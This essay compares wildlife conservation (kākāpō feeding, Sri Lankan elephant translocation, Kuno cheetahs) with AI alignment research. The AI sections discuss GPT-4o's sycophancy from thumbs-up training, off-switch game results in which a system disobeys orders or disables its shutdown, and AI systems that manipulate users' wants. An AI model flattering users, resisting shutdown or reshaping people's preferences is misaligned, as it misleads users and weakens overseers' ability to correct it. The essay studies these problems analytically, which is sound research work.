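The kākāpō is a large, flightless, nocturnal parrot from New Zealand. Introduced predators nearly wiped it out, and between 1980 and 1997 conservationists moved every bird they could find to islands without cats or stoats. The adults survived well there but raised very few young. *Saving the kakapo* (Clout and Merton, 1998) reports that only six had reached independence since 1982, only one of them female. By 1995, 51 birds were left.

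Staff tried supplementary feeding, which means giving wild animals food to help them survive or breed. They put out nuts, apples and sweet potatoes, hoping that more females would nest. Early results from Little Barrier Island looked excellent. Conservation Evidence, which summarises studies of conservation methods, gives 11 breeding attempts in 35 bird-years for fed females, against one in 82 for unfed females. (A bird-year is one bird followed for one year.)

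Researchers then looked at the sex of the young. *Effects of supplementary feeding on the offspring sex ratio of kakapo* (Clout, Elliott and Robertson, 2002) found a significant excess of males in the clutches of fed females. *Food for sex* (ConservationBytes, 2013) reports that 67% of the offspring of fed mothers were male, compared with 29% for unfed mothers. These percentages come from few birds, and *A simulation of the future of kakapo* (Elliott, 2006) notes that the estimate for unmanaged birds rests on only eight clutches. But the species already had too many males, so even a smaller skew toward males would have mattered.

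Clout and colleagues looked for the skew because of sex allocation theory, which deals with when natural selection favours having sons or daughters. Male kākāpō display to females, who choose among them and then raise the chicks alone. Eason, Elliott and colleagues found in *Breeding biology of kakapo (Strigops habroptilus)* (2006) that five of 33 males had sired 55 of 80 fertile eggs, an average of 11 each, while the other 28 males averaged less than one. Part of that gap is artificial, because managers removed males they thought were infertile, but a strong son may still father many chicks while a weak one fathers none. A daughter is less risky, because she can breed without competing for a mate. So selection should favour mothers that have more sons when they are in good condition and more daughters when they are not. Managers had been feeding the mothers generously, which put them in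 the condition that favours sons.

A team led by Bruce Robertson changed the feeding on Codfish Island in the southern winter of 2001. Scoop's *Evolutionary theory aids species conservation* (2006) reports that females likely to be below the 1.5 kg breeding threshold by December could eat as much as they liked, while heavier ones got limited rations. According to ConservationBytes, the first group had eight females and the second had six, and all 14 had unlimited food again after mating.

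The team then sexed the fertile eggs and found 16 males and 19 females, with a nearly even split in both groups (nine to ten in one and seven to nine in the other). If the old ratio of two males to one female had still applied, the chance of so few males would have been about 1%. The diet may not fully explain the change, because the trial had no heavy females that stayed on unlimited food and 2002 brought an exceptional fruit crop.

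A head count could not have revealed any of this. The number of kākāpō was rising from 1995, and a son adds as much to the total as a daughter. But the number of females limits how fast the population can grow, because males do nothing to raise chicks and a few of them can fertilise most of the eggs. Thirty chicks would include ten females at the old ratio and 15 at an even one. The total would be the same for years in both cases, because females don't start breeding until they are about nine to eleven. Robertson told Scoop that the excess of sons, if uncorrected, could have delayed the species' recovery by more than a century.

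Elliott's forecasts count only females, as do the milestones at which managers planned to reduce their work, the first at 53 and the next at 150. He arrived at 53 by simulating unmanaged flocks and finding the starting size at which 80% still had at least 50 females after 20 years.

Managers had introduced feeding to make kakapo breed more often. *Productivity of kakapo* (Elliott, Eason and colleagues, 2006) concluded that it had also failed to do this, because females nest only in years when certain trees fruit heavily. Feeding did help chicks survive. After staff introduced a package of new methods in 1995, including food for nesting mothers and protection from rats, the share of hatched chicks that left the nest rose from 27% to 82%.

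The kākāpō programme is among the most controlling in conservation. Staff put a radio tag on every female, watch nests by infrared camera and lay heat pads over the eggs while the mother is out. By Holling and Meffe's account, this much control should be dangerous, yet the population grew from 51 to 86 in seven years. This may be because the programme never cut back its research. If so, the harm in other cases may come less from tight control than from managers who stop studying the population.

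The argument so far relies heavily on one species, and some harms take decades to appear. *Hidden impacts of conservation management on fertility of the critically endangered kākāpō* (2023) reports lower egg fertility when a female mates only once, as happened in 48% of 217 clutches. The study suggests that managers may have contributed to this by keeping the birds too spread out.

### The chatbot that flattered people

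On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Within days, users posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas and congratulating someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. AI researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is untrue or bad for them.

The cause was at least partly a proxy measure. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers score its answers and adjust it to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-up is a reasonable sign that an answer helped, but people also click it because an answer pleased them, and both clicks count the same in training. If praise raises the score even slightly, many rounds of training can produce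 a lot of praise. In a post in May, OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the update, the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It later called that decision wrong. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it checked whether people liked the answers, which was close to what the model had just been trained for.

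By Sunday 27 April the model's sycophancy was obvious. OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics were good.

People noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days but took years to find the shortage of kākāpō daughters. One reason is that ChatGPT's users could complain in public. But they complained because the flattery was ridiculous. A milder version that left each user a little too sure of themselves would probably have received many thumbs-up and few complaints.

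### Measuring wellbeing instead

An obvious remedy is to measure something closer to what matters. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that developers should make human flourishing a technical goal. It points out that the usual training methods rely on people's preferences between answers, which may not match what helps people flourish. Most existing tests check for failures, such as false statements or toxic language, and a model could pass them all without doing anyone much good.

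They draw on research that takes flourishing to include physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, in a mix that varies between people and cultures. Their paper offers a research agenda and does not claim to be a full solution, so it is not evidence that training on wellbeing works.

Measuring wellbeing over months would remove some of the difficulty. A user who stopped taking necessary medication might be delighted with ChatGPT's answer that evening and very ill six weeks later, and only the later measurement would detect the harm. But a developer would wait months for each result and struggle to tell which of several hundred conversations had caused it. The developer might be tempted to train on an earlier predictor of wellbeing, such as how calm people sound at the end of a chat. That would be a new proxy measure, and a model could learn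 to make people sound calm without improving their wellbeing.

Even the slow measure can mislead when a system is optimized to raise it. People judge their lives partly against their expectations, so a system could raise reported satisfaction by persuading them to expect less. Nussbaum's worry about animals that never wish for a better life because they have never known one applies here too. Surveys may also miss the users a system has served worst, because they have stopped using it or stopped responding.

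Tracking several measures could make this easier to detect, since a model that lowers people's ambitions might also weaken their friendships. Somebody still has to decide how much each measure counts. Laukkonen and colleagues would leave that decision to users and communities. They warn that treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise risks paternalism, and they distinguish guidance that people have agreed to from goals that others set for them. This is probably the most useful part of their proposal, because people can recognise a bad goal and change it, while a fixed score stays the same. The safeguard is weaker when the system people talk to every day also shapes what they want.

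Kākāpō staff were able to discover the shortage of female chicks because they had recorded the sex of chicks before anyone used it to guide management. An AI company could similarly keep some measures of wellbeing out of training and use them only as a check before release. This should work for a while. But if the company retrains the model whenever it fails the check and releases the first version that passes, the check becomes a target too, because the company is selecting for models that do well on it.

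## Finding out what the protected want

Kākāpō staff and OpenAI both chose their measures on others' behalf. A protector can also try to find out what the protected want, and use that to check its idea of what is good for them. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) cites the biologist Marian Dawkins, who argued that the simplest way to give animals good lives is to keep them healthy and give them what they want. An animal can't say what it wants, so researchers infer this from what it chooses, how hard it will work to get something and where it goes.

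### Choice tests, work tests and tracking collars

In a choice test, researchers offer an animal two things and record which one it uses more or spends more time with. They can rank several things by running many of these tests. *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand* reports that mice preferred almond milk to apple juice, apple juice to tap water, and tap water to dilute acid or bitter quinine.

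Letting an animal choose is a simple method, but it only compares the options on offer. *Welfare Through Competence* notes that choices often show relative preferences. An animal that picks one cage over another may therefore dislike both. A ranking also doesn't show how strongly the animal prefers one option to the next. A mouse given apple juice instead of a drink it likes more might hardly notice, or might mind a great deal.

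Work tests measure how strongly an animal wants something. Researchers have it press a lever, cross water or push a weighted door to reach the thing, and then they make the task harder. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* interprets the results in terms borrowed from economics. The thing is a necessity if the animal keeps getting about as much of it as before, and a luxury if the animal soon gives up. In *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?*, researchers put weighted doors between turkeys and different kinds of flooring. They recorded what share of the birds pushed the heaviest door and compared this with how hard the birds would push for feed, the standard yardstick in such tests.

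The two methods can give opposite answers. Englund and Cronin describe American mink that spent four times as long in their nest boxes as in their swimming baths, but worked much harder to reach the baths. The mink's levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose when researchers shut them out of the baths, but not when they lost the nest boxes. A manager who needed space and judged by hours of use would have removed the baths.

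Neither test shows that an animal benefits from getting what it wants. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* points out that animals do not always choose what is best for their health, and that an animal can prefer something without suffering when it is missing. A paternalistic protector can therefore always claim that the animal has chosen badly. That claim would be hard to defend for the mink, because their stress hormone levels were consistent with the effort they made.

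Managers of wild animals can seldom run tests like these, and rely more on tracks from radio collars. The big advantage of collars is that nobody designs the options, so an animal can reveal a want that no researcher thought to test. Nobody at Kuno, for example, would have built a choice test that included a place 150 km away. But a track doesn't show why an animal went somewhere. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, point out that a large territory may just be the area an animal needs to find enough food, water and shelter. They quote the zoo biologist Heini Hediger, who called animals that range widely "victims of forces they cannot control". However, some wide-ranging carnivores develop repetitive, apparently pointless movements in zoos even when their keepers meet their other needs, which suggests that these animals do want the space.

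Other animals can also make it hard to tell what an animal wants from where it goes. Edelblutte, Krithivasan and Hayek cite a case in India where reintroduced tigers drove leopards out of a protected area and into places where people lived. If one of those leopards had worn a tracking collar, it would have seemed to prefer villages. They also note that bold animals are more likely to turn up in counts, so a manager may know little about what the shy ones want. An animal that leaves the place where people have put it, as some Sri Lankan elephants did, provides stronger evidence. It probably wants something it can't get there, though tracking it won't show what that is.

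All these methods measure what an animal currently wants, and confinement can change that. Martin Seligman's helpless dogs no longer tried to escape electric shocks, even ones they could avoid, so in a work test they would have seemed not to mind them. A milder version of this could affect any captive animal. A mink that has never swum, for example, might not push a door to reach water. Researchers can let animals try each option first, repeat the test months later, and compare the results with stress hormone levels. But trying the options may change what the animals want, and then somebody has to decide whether to trust the old wants or the new ones.

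### Control for its own sake

Suppose a protector could predict exactly what an animal would choose and always supplied it. The animal could then miss only the act of choosing, and there is fairly good evidence that some animals do miss it.

Englund and Cronin describe monkeys that could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise. Their cortisol levels were about the same as those of monkeys that never heard the noise, while monkeys that heard it and had no lever had higher levels. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of control from the effect of noise, because the monkeys with a lever may also have heard less of it. Another study found that marmosets did better with extra light and heat, and better still when they could control them.

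An experiment by Perdue and colleagues separates control from its results more cleanly. Monkeys had a series of computer tasks to complete and picked between two icons on the screen. One icon let the monkey choose the order of the tasks, and the other let the computer set it. The monkeys preferred to choose, but this might only have meant that they liked a particular order. So the researchers had the computer copy the order that the monkey had chosen earlier. The monkeys now gained nothing by choosing, since the computer used an order they had picked themselves and choosing earned no greater reward. They still preferred the icon that let them choose.

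The copied order may have been out of date, because a monkey may prefer a different order on another day, but other results make this less likely to be the full explanation. In one study, capuchin monkeys performed better when they chose the order than when the computer used an order matched to their established preferences, even though they already had plenty of choices in their living quarters. In another study, an icon shrank each time the monkey passed it over and would eventually disappear. The capuchins occasionally picked the icon they liked less, apparently to keep it available.

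Having an option may help even an animal that rarely uses it. Polar bears at one zoo made fewer repetitive movements and played more when they could enter private dens, yet they spent hardly any extra time there. *The agency domain and behavioral interactions* argues that perceived control affects how animals respond to challenges, whether or not they exercise it. It describes how trainers apply this by teaching dogs to rest their chins on a support to signal consent. The dog can withdraw consent at any time, and the trainer must then stop.

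Most of this evidence comes from captive primates, and choosing the order of computer tasks is very different from choosing where to live. Englund and Cronin also say that researchers don't know whether too many options overwhelm animals, or what happens when keepers grant control and later remove it. They suggest making animals work for the chance to choose, which would show how much they value control, not just whether they prefer it.

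Browning and Veit separate two reasons why freedom might matter to animal welfare. It could be valuable as a means, because a free animal can find food, mates and company, or it could be valuable in itself. They also argue that freedom comes in degrees and in different kinds. A wild animal usually has more space and more decisions to make, but rivals, predators and hunger restrict it, while a well-kept zoo animal is free from hunger and can spend more of its time on things it enjoys. Browning and Veit conclude that nobody can settle by reasoning alone whether captivity harms animals, and they call for studies that compare the welfare of wild and captive animals.

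This is a fair challenge both to campaigners who assume that any enclosure is harmful and to zoos that assume good care is enough. It depends on defining welfare by feelings, which Browning and Veit do partly because a definition based on natural living would condemn captivity whatever the evidence showed. Nussbaum would say they have left out much of what captive animals lose. But the monkeys' preference matters even on their definition, because if animals enjoy choosing, a protector that supplies everything except choice still deprives them of something they enjoy.

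### Three assumptions about wild animals

Outside the laboratory, managers have often assumed they already knew what animals wanted. For their 2022 review, Edelblutte and her colleagues collected peer-reviewed evaluations of wildlife management by searching for common methods such as fencing, reintroduction and translocation (capturing wild animals and releasing them elsewhere). They added their own research on leopards, deer, macaques and wolves, then looked for assumptions shared by interventions that had unexpected results.

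In the United States, people who assumed that coyotes' behaviour was fixed put plastic collars around the necks of sheep to protect them, but the coyotes attacked the sheep's hindquarters instead. Officials in India assumed that leopards belong in pristine habitat and moved them from the edges of towns into the middle of protected areas, expecting fewer attacks on people. The leopards travelled long distances back towards their old ranges, and attacks increased.

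The US National Park Service wanted to remove feral horses from the Ozarks and disregarded many residents' attachment to them. Its managers misjudged the residents at least as badly as they misjudged the horses, and after years of conflict the horses were still there.

The review's table lists 21 failures like these. Edelblutte and colleagues call it a sample, and they chose cases because the results were unexpected, so it cannot show how often translocations or fences fail, or whether managers who succeeded had made the same assumptions. The Center for Environmental and Animal Protection's *Animals As Agents in Their Own Conservation* (2024), a brief that Hayek wrote about the review, says that programmes have more success when they treat animals as partners. That may well be true, but showing it would require comparing programmes that treat animals this way with programmes that don't.

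The Revelator describes one encouraging case in the Dutch city of Leiden, where gulls nested noisily on roofs and tore open rubbish bags. A politician proposed shooting them, but the gulls escaped the cull. A bird protection group suggested stronger bags, ropes to make the roofs unsuitable, and nesting islands near the coast. It also suggested watching which places the gulls preferred, which amounts to an outdoor choice test.

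### The off-switch game

An AI system that learns by watching people has much the same difficulty as a manager reading a cheetah's track. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on inferring goals from behaviour when different goals recommend the same action. Suppose a woman takes the stairs. Someone who wants exercise will always take them, while someone who only wants to get upstairs might use the stairs and the lift equally often. If an observer starts out thinking the two goals equally likely, seeing her take the stairs raises the probability that she wants exercise to only two in three, however rational she is.

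Unlike the wildlife manager, the AI system can ask those it protects what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offers a simple model of when it would have a reason to ask. A robot has a plan that may be good or bad for a person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for her to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to benefit her, but it doesn't know exactly what she values.

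If the person always approves good plans and stops bad ones, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure which kind of plan it has. The robot learns about the plan from her decision, whereas it would learn nothing about the plan from being switched off by lightning. This gives a system a reason for deference, which means leaving a decision to a person even when the system's own estimate favors a different choice.

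*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell, one of the model's inventors. Alice's assistant, Rob, is considering booking her an expensive hotel. He thinks the booking could be worth anything from -40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If he asks, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident and thinks the range is -10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. He should still ask, but the gain from asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

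Real people also make mistakes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. Their model therefore weighs the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants against the person's tendency to make mistakes.

Suppose a system is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability p, which is at least 0.5, and -10 otherwise, while stopping is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth 10p - 10(1 - p), or 20p - 10. If the system asks first, the person answers wrongly at rate e, so she allows a good action with probability p(1 - e) and a bad one with probability (1 - p)e. Asking is therefore worth 10p(1 - e) - 10(1 - p)e, or 10p - 10e. This is better than acting without asking only if e is below 1 - p, the probability that the action is bad for her.

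| System's confidence (p) | Value of acting | Value of asking someone who errs 10% of the time | Asking is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

The person is equally reliable in every row, but by the last one the system no longer has a reason to ask her. If its confidence is justified, not asking is the correct result in this model, because she would veto more good actions than bad ones. But the system uses its own estimate of p, and nothing in the formula checks that estimate. Suppose it is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time. It acts without asking because it expects to gain half a point by doing so, but it gets 2 points on average when asking would have got it 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective,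 so designers can't solve the problem by making a system doubt everything.

The model also gives no value to choice itself. A good hotel is worth the same to Alice whether she approved it or Rob just booked it, so a system that predicted her perfectly would have no reason to consult her. The task-order experiment suggests that monkeys do value choosing. Suppose making the decision is itself worth 1 point to the person. Asking is then worth 10p - 10e + 1, and it beats acting as long as e is below 1 - p + 0.1. A system that is 95% confident would now defer to anyone who errs less than 15% of the time, and even a completely certain one would defer to someone who errs less than 10% of the time. Empowerment objectives, which reward a system for keeping people's options open, also give choice some weight. In either case, someone has to decide how much weight to give it, and the evidence from animals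 doesn't provide a number.

### How a system becomes too sure

In the off-switch game, the robot starts with some level of uncertainty. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that learns what a person values from a series of her orders. If she sometimes gives a bad order, the robot can do better for her than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

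This goes wrong if the robot's model of what people value leaves something out. Suppose a robot plans car journeys by time and cost, but its owner also cares about scenery. When she asks for the coast road, the robot can only interpret the order as a mistake, so it gives her later orders less weight. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should, and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary, but still did well. The officials who moved the Indian leopards perhaps also had an incomplete model, one that left out whatever drew the animals back, so going home looked like misbehaviour.

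Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking how often the orders fit its model of the person. If they fail to fit too often, the robot should keep obeying. The researchers eventually want robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but they advise designers to err on the side of obedience until then. This advice is sensible, though the trial only catches errors that show up while it is running.

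Carey (2017) is more pessimistic in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the approach behind the off-switch game. He shows that if a programming error gives a system the wrong model of human values, it may ignore an instruction to shut down even though it is uncertain in all the ways its designers intended. This is a serious weakness, because an off switch is meant for cases when something has gone wrong, and here the reason to respect it depends on the rest of the system being right. Carey would rather rely on a small, carefully verified mechanism that obeys shutdown commands, although he finds that a faulty system might still avoid situations where the mechanism applies. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that when people are imperfectly rational, a system will leave its off switch alone only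 if it is uncertain, and warns against building AI on models that ignore uncertainty.

Later critics have questioned the other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original's formulas for the robot's beliefs and the person's errors typically unrealistic, and replaces them with a more general result. A bigger problem is that the original model assumes the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, only the AI knows which system its code suits, and they can't share what they know. Suitable code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Unsuitable code has a payoff of −5 on the old system,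 which it crashes, and −1 on the new one.

If the AI always asks, the best she can do is refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If it runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to 1.75. She does better when the AI sometimes doesn't ask, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her goals. Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer to her. Giving her more information can even make the AI defer less. This matters for a protector because it will often know more than those in its care. Wildlife managers know more than a cheetah does about roads and snares, and that is often their reason for overriding it.

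Asking can also lose its value as a source of information. Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice. In the second hotel example, where asking gains only half a point, Rob would do better not to ask if it misheard more than about one answer in 80. Neth adds that an AI designed to be especially careful about worst cases might rationally avoid information that could mislead it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a system with another way to learn what people want may prefer to disable its off switch and learn that way before deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. This possibility matters more for an AI that has already read years of someone's messages.

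None of this refutes the original result, which was always conditional. Uncertainty gives a system a reason to ask people what they want, but that reason weakens as the system learns to predict them.

### When the system changes what people want

A protector that people deal with every day will change what they want, as captivity changes what animals want. The discussion so far has assumed that a person's wants stay fixed while the system tries to discover them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which wants an AI should serve when it influences them.

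In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates them and rates being shown one at -100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If the system tries to maximise the ratings Bob gives at the time, its best policy over three or more rounds is to convert him. It can do this without misreading him, because each rating accurately reflects what he thinks when he gives it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks implicitly pursue this kind of objective.

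Holding the system to what Bob wanted at the start works if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one, and if he begins to doubt, it will try to restore his belief. Asking him again every few months might not help, because by then he may ask to stay as he is. A system with a shorter planning horizon would have less opportunity for slow manipulation, but it would also ignore slow damage. It might serve clickbait that pleases users today but makes them distrust its recommendations later.

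Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most careful objective permits a policy only if every version of the person the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. For Bob, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. A tutor or a therapist might fail the same test, even though people go to them to change. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wants count.

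A reliable off switch would not remove the problem, because the system may influence Alice's decision before she makes it. As Neth notes, even a proposal might change what she wants, and a system that always lets her switch it off could still have an incentive to make her easier to satisfy.

Detecting such influence requires a comparison, because Carroll and colleagues define it as a difference from how the person's wants would have developed if the system had done nothing. Researchers can at least compare captive animals with wild ones of the same species, as Browning and Veit ask. For people, a developer could randomly give some new users a version of the system that does less, and ask both groups over the following year what they want from their lives. This experiment would be most informative before nearly everyone talks to AI systems. After that, the people in the comparison group will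 have friends, teachers and employers whose wants the systems have already changed.

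## Moving, confining and responding to resistance

Some animals will act against a protector's plans, however carefully it studies what they want. When an elephant walks into a rice field or a cheetah crosses a park boundary, managers have to decide how much force to use.

### From protecting habitat to killing

Suppose an elephant raids a village's rice at night. Managers have seven main options, ordered here roughly by how much choice they leave the elephant, from most to none.

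The gentlest method is to protect habitat, by keeping farms and roads off the land elephants use so that fewer of them come near the village. The elephants still decide where to go. *Memory-Based Navigation in Elephants* (Morel, Guldemond and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that elephants travel largely by memory. In Namibia, for example, some walked up to 50 km to a waterhole, passing closer but less reliable ones. Keeping old routes open lets elephants keep using what they know. But protecting habitat can take years, and other people usually want the land.

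Villagers can also deter the elephant with spotlights and noise, which make the rice less attractive without closing off the field. This is cheap and can start the same night, but elephants in South Asia learned to tolerate such deterrents, according to the Boston University review.

A fence works even while people sleep. Fencing a park restricts an elephant more than fencing a field, because it keeps the elephant out of everything beyond the park rather than out of one field.

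Moving the elephant separates it from people who might kill it or be killed by it. Managers choose where it will live, but after its release it is free to feed, roam and mate. Moving it also lets officials show an angry village that they have done something.

Confining an animal protects it from traffic, predators and farmers, and lets vets reach it quickly. The animal can still make choices, but only among what its keepers provide.

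Sterilising animals reduces their numbers over several years without killing any of them. Its place in this order is debatable, because a sterilised elephant in its own forest has more day-to-day freedom than a fertile one in a pen. I put it after confinement because managers can release a confined animal but usually can't reverse surgery. A contraceptive that wears off in a year belongs much earlier.

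Killing is the only option certain to stop that elephant. If the elephant has already killed several people, it is hard to tell the village to wait for better land-use planning. But killing one raider may not protect the rice, since in parts of Africa other elephants took over the raiding after raiders were killed.

Moving is an attractive compromise, because it gets rid of the animal without killing it. Wildlife agencies move hundreds of Asian elephants a year.

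### Sixteen moves in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka has about 6,000 elephants, and more than 70% of them live outside protected areas. Conflict between elephants and people kills over 70 people and 200 elephants there each year. When the wildlife department blames a male elephant for a serious incident, it may drug him, load him onto a truck and release him in a national park. The department wants to make the village safer and save the elephant from being shot.

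In *Problem-Elephant Translocation* (2012), Fernando, Leimgruber and colleagues tested whether this works. They put GPS collars on 12 of these males and followed them through 16 moves, averaging 135 km, because the department moved two of them twice and one three times. All the release parks had plenty of food and water, and herds of females. For comparison, the team tracked 12 males that the department had left in their usual ranges. Ten of these also had a record of causing trouble, so the comparison was not simply between troublesome elephants and harmless ones.

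All 12 of the moved elephants left a park at least once. The elephant walked out after 14 of the 16 moves, half the time within a week. After the other two, somebody shot him inside the park. Electric fences didn't stop the elephants from leaving. One male, Galli, spent two months in a narrow area beside a fence before he broke through it.

Officials moved one elephant, Homey, three times. In March 2006 they took him 48 km to Yala National Park. He broke through the boundary fence and was home in five days. In October they took him 46 km to a different park, and he was home in 41 days. In August 2007 they took him 162 km to a park. He left it on the third day and covered 62 km towards home in four days, but then walked into a town, and people chased him back to where he had started. He settled at the edge of the park and raided the villages around it, where people shot him repeatedly. He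 died of his wounds 15 months after the third move.

At home between moves, Homey had ranged over only about 130 to 150 km², roughly half the average for the resident males, so by that measure he was quite settled there.

Others did not find their way back. Brigadier walked 96 km, reached the sea and swam out. The navy happened to spot him 5 km offshore, and divers got a rope around him and brought him back to land. He died six months later after falling into a well. Four elephants, including Galli, settled near the park where officials had released them, but most of them kept raiding crops.

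In the first ten days after release, the elephant headed towards home in 11 of the 16 moves. This is fairly weak evidence of homing, because if the elephants had set off in random directions, 11 or more of the moves would still have led towards home about one time in ten. The routes of individual elephants like Homey are stronger evidence.

The policy seems to have failed the people it was meant to protect. The moved elephants killed five people and four of them entered major towns, while the resident elephants did neither. The moved elephants also covered nearly four times as much ground, and Fernando and colleagues think that not knowing the land made them more likely to run into people unexpectedly.

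It seems to have failed the elephants too. Five of the 12 moved males died, four of them from gunshots, compared with one of the 12 residents. Fernando and colleagues report a death rate of 0.44 per elephant per year of tracking for the moved males and 0.10 for the residents. The first rate is a little too high because it includes Homey, whom the team tracked for only 17 days of the 15 months before he died. Without him it is about 0.35, still more than three times the residents' rate.

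Fernando and colleagues conclude that moving problem elephants defeats both its aims and moves the problem along with the elephant. They want the department to phase out the practice and focus on land-use plans that reduce crop raiding. They blame public and political pressure for keeping the practice going.

Each group had only 12 elephants, so some of these comparisons could easily be misleading. If one unusually dangerous elephant killed several of the five people, most of the difference in human deaths would come from him. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the department usually moves an elephant after a major incident such as a death or a wrecked house. It sometimes catches the wrong one, because most incidents happen at night and the capture comes days or weeks later. Galli and another of the moved males never raided crops afterwards, so they may have been the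 wrong elephants.

Fernando and colleagues also accept that taking an elephant away may calm a village after an attack. A full assessment would weigh that relief against the harm elsewhere. But none of these doubts affects the most basic result, that the parks did not keep the elephants in.

### Cheetahs that would not stay in Kuno

Kuno's managers had similar trouble with their cheetahs. One of them, Oban, left the park on 2 April 2023 and came back by himself after about ten hours, according to The Statesman's *Cheetah flees with one name returns with another*. Managers later recaptured him twice and eventually put him in an enclosure.

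Another male, Agni, had even less time outside. In August 2023 staff recaptured the free cheetahs because of worries about their health and kept them in enclosures for about four months. Staff released Agni and three others starting on 17 December. By Christmas Eve he had crossed into Rajasthan, and officials drugged him, brought him back and enclosed him again, The Wire reported.

All this requires a lot of sedation. An official inspection counted 110 tranquillisations in the project's first two years, according to Indian Masterminds' *Kuno Cheetahs Sedated 110 Times in Two Years*. If few of those were for cubs, each imported cheetah was sedated about three times a year, more than the two that Muliya and colleagues reported. A park official told ThePrint that the project was still in its first phase, when staff had to move the animals, and that vets examined each animal before and after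 sedation. The activist Ajay Dubey replied that so much sedation was likely to harm the cheetahs' long-term health.

In mid-September 2026, four years after the first cheetahs arrived, Kuno had 49. Of these, 17 were in the wild and 32 were in enclosures, according to Free Press Journal's *4 Years Of Project Cheetah Kuno Records 52 Survivors*. Hindustan Times' *55 big cats, 17 of them in the wild* (2026) reports that some experts think the programme has drifted towards captive breeding. However, 19 of the 32 enclosed animals were cubs less than a year old, and 17 of the 30 older cheetahs were free.

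By then 23 cheetahs, including cubs, had died at Kuno, and at least three more died in the following six weeks. Staff found Gaurav, the last of the Namibian males, weak and dehydrated, and he died on 21 September. That left two of the original eight Namibian cheetahs (The Namibian, 2026). In October an eight-month-old cub died of unknown causes (Free Press Journal, *Project Cheetah Suffers Setback As Namibian Cheetah Aasha's 8-Month-Old Cub Found Dead*). Later that month a 19-month-old cheetah died after vets removed five firearm pellets from its body (Choubey, 2026, *First suspected poaching of cheetah in seven decades prompts central probe*).

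Births have outnumbered these losses. India's cheetah total reached 66 on 4 December, including a litter born at Kuno that day, according to Mid-Day's *International Cheetah Day 2026* (2026).

The births are also the best argument for enclosures. By October 2026 cheetahs at Kuno had produced 58 cubs in 14 litters, 40 of which were alive. Free Press Journal's *MP's Kuno Records 69% Cheetah Cub Survival Rate*, which draws on a park newsletter, reports that 13 of the litters were born in enclosures, where there are no large predators. All 40 surviving cubs were among the 54 born in those litters. The other litter was born in the wild, and in May a monitoring team found all four cubs partly eaten. Officials thought leopards had probably killed them, according to The Caravan's *The dying cats and dubious science of Project Cheetah*.

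A second wild litter, of four cubs, was born on 20 November. On 5 December the mother travelled beyond the range of her radio collar, and staff found only one cub at the den. They rescued it the next day and placed it with a female in an enclosure, according to The New Indian Express' *Kuno cheetah fosters compatriot's cub after mother goes missing* (2026). Staff did not know what had happened to the other three.

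An enclosure is therefore a good place to breed cheetahs, but the park warns that these survival rates are weak evidence of how cubs would do in the wild, where the project wants them to live.

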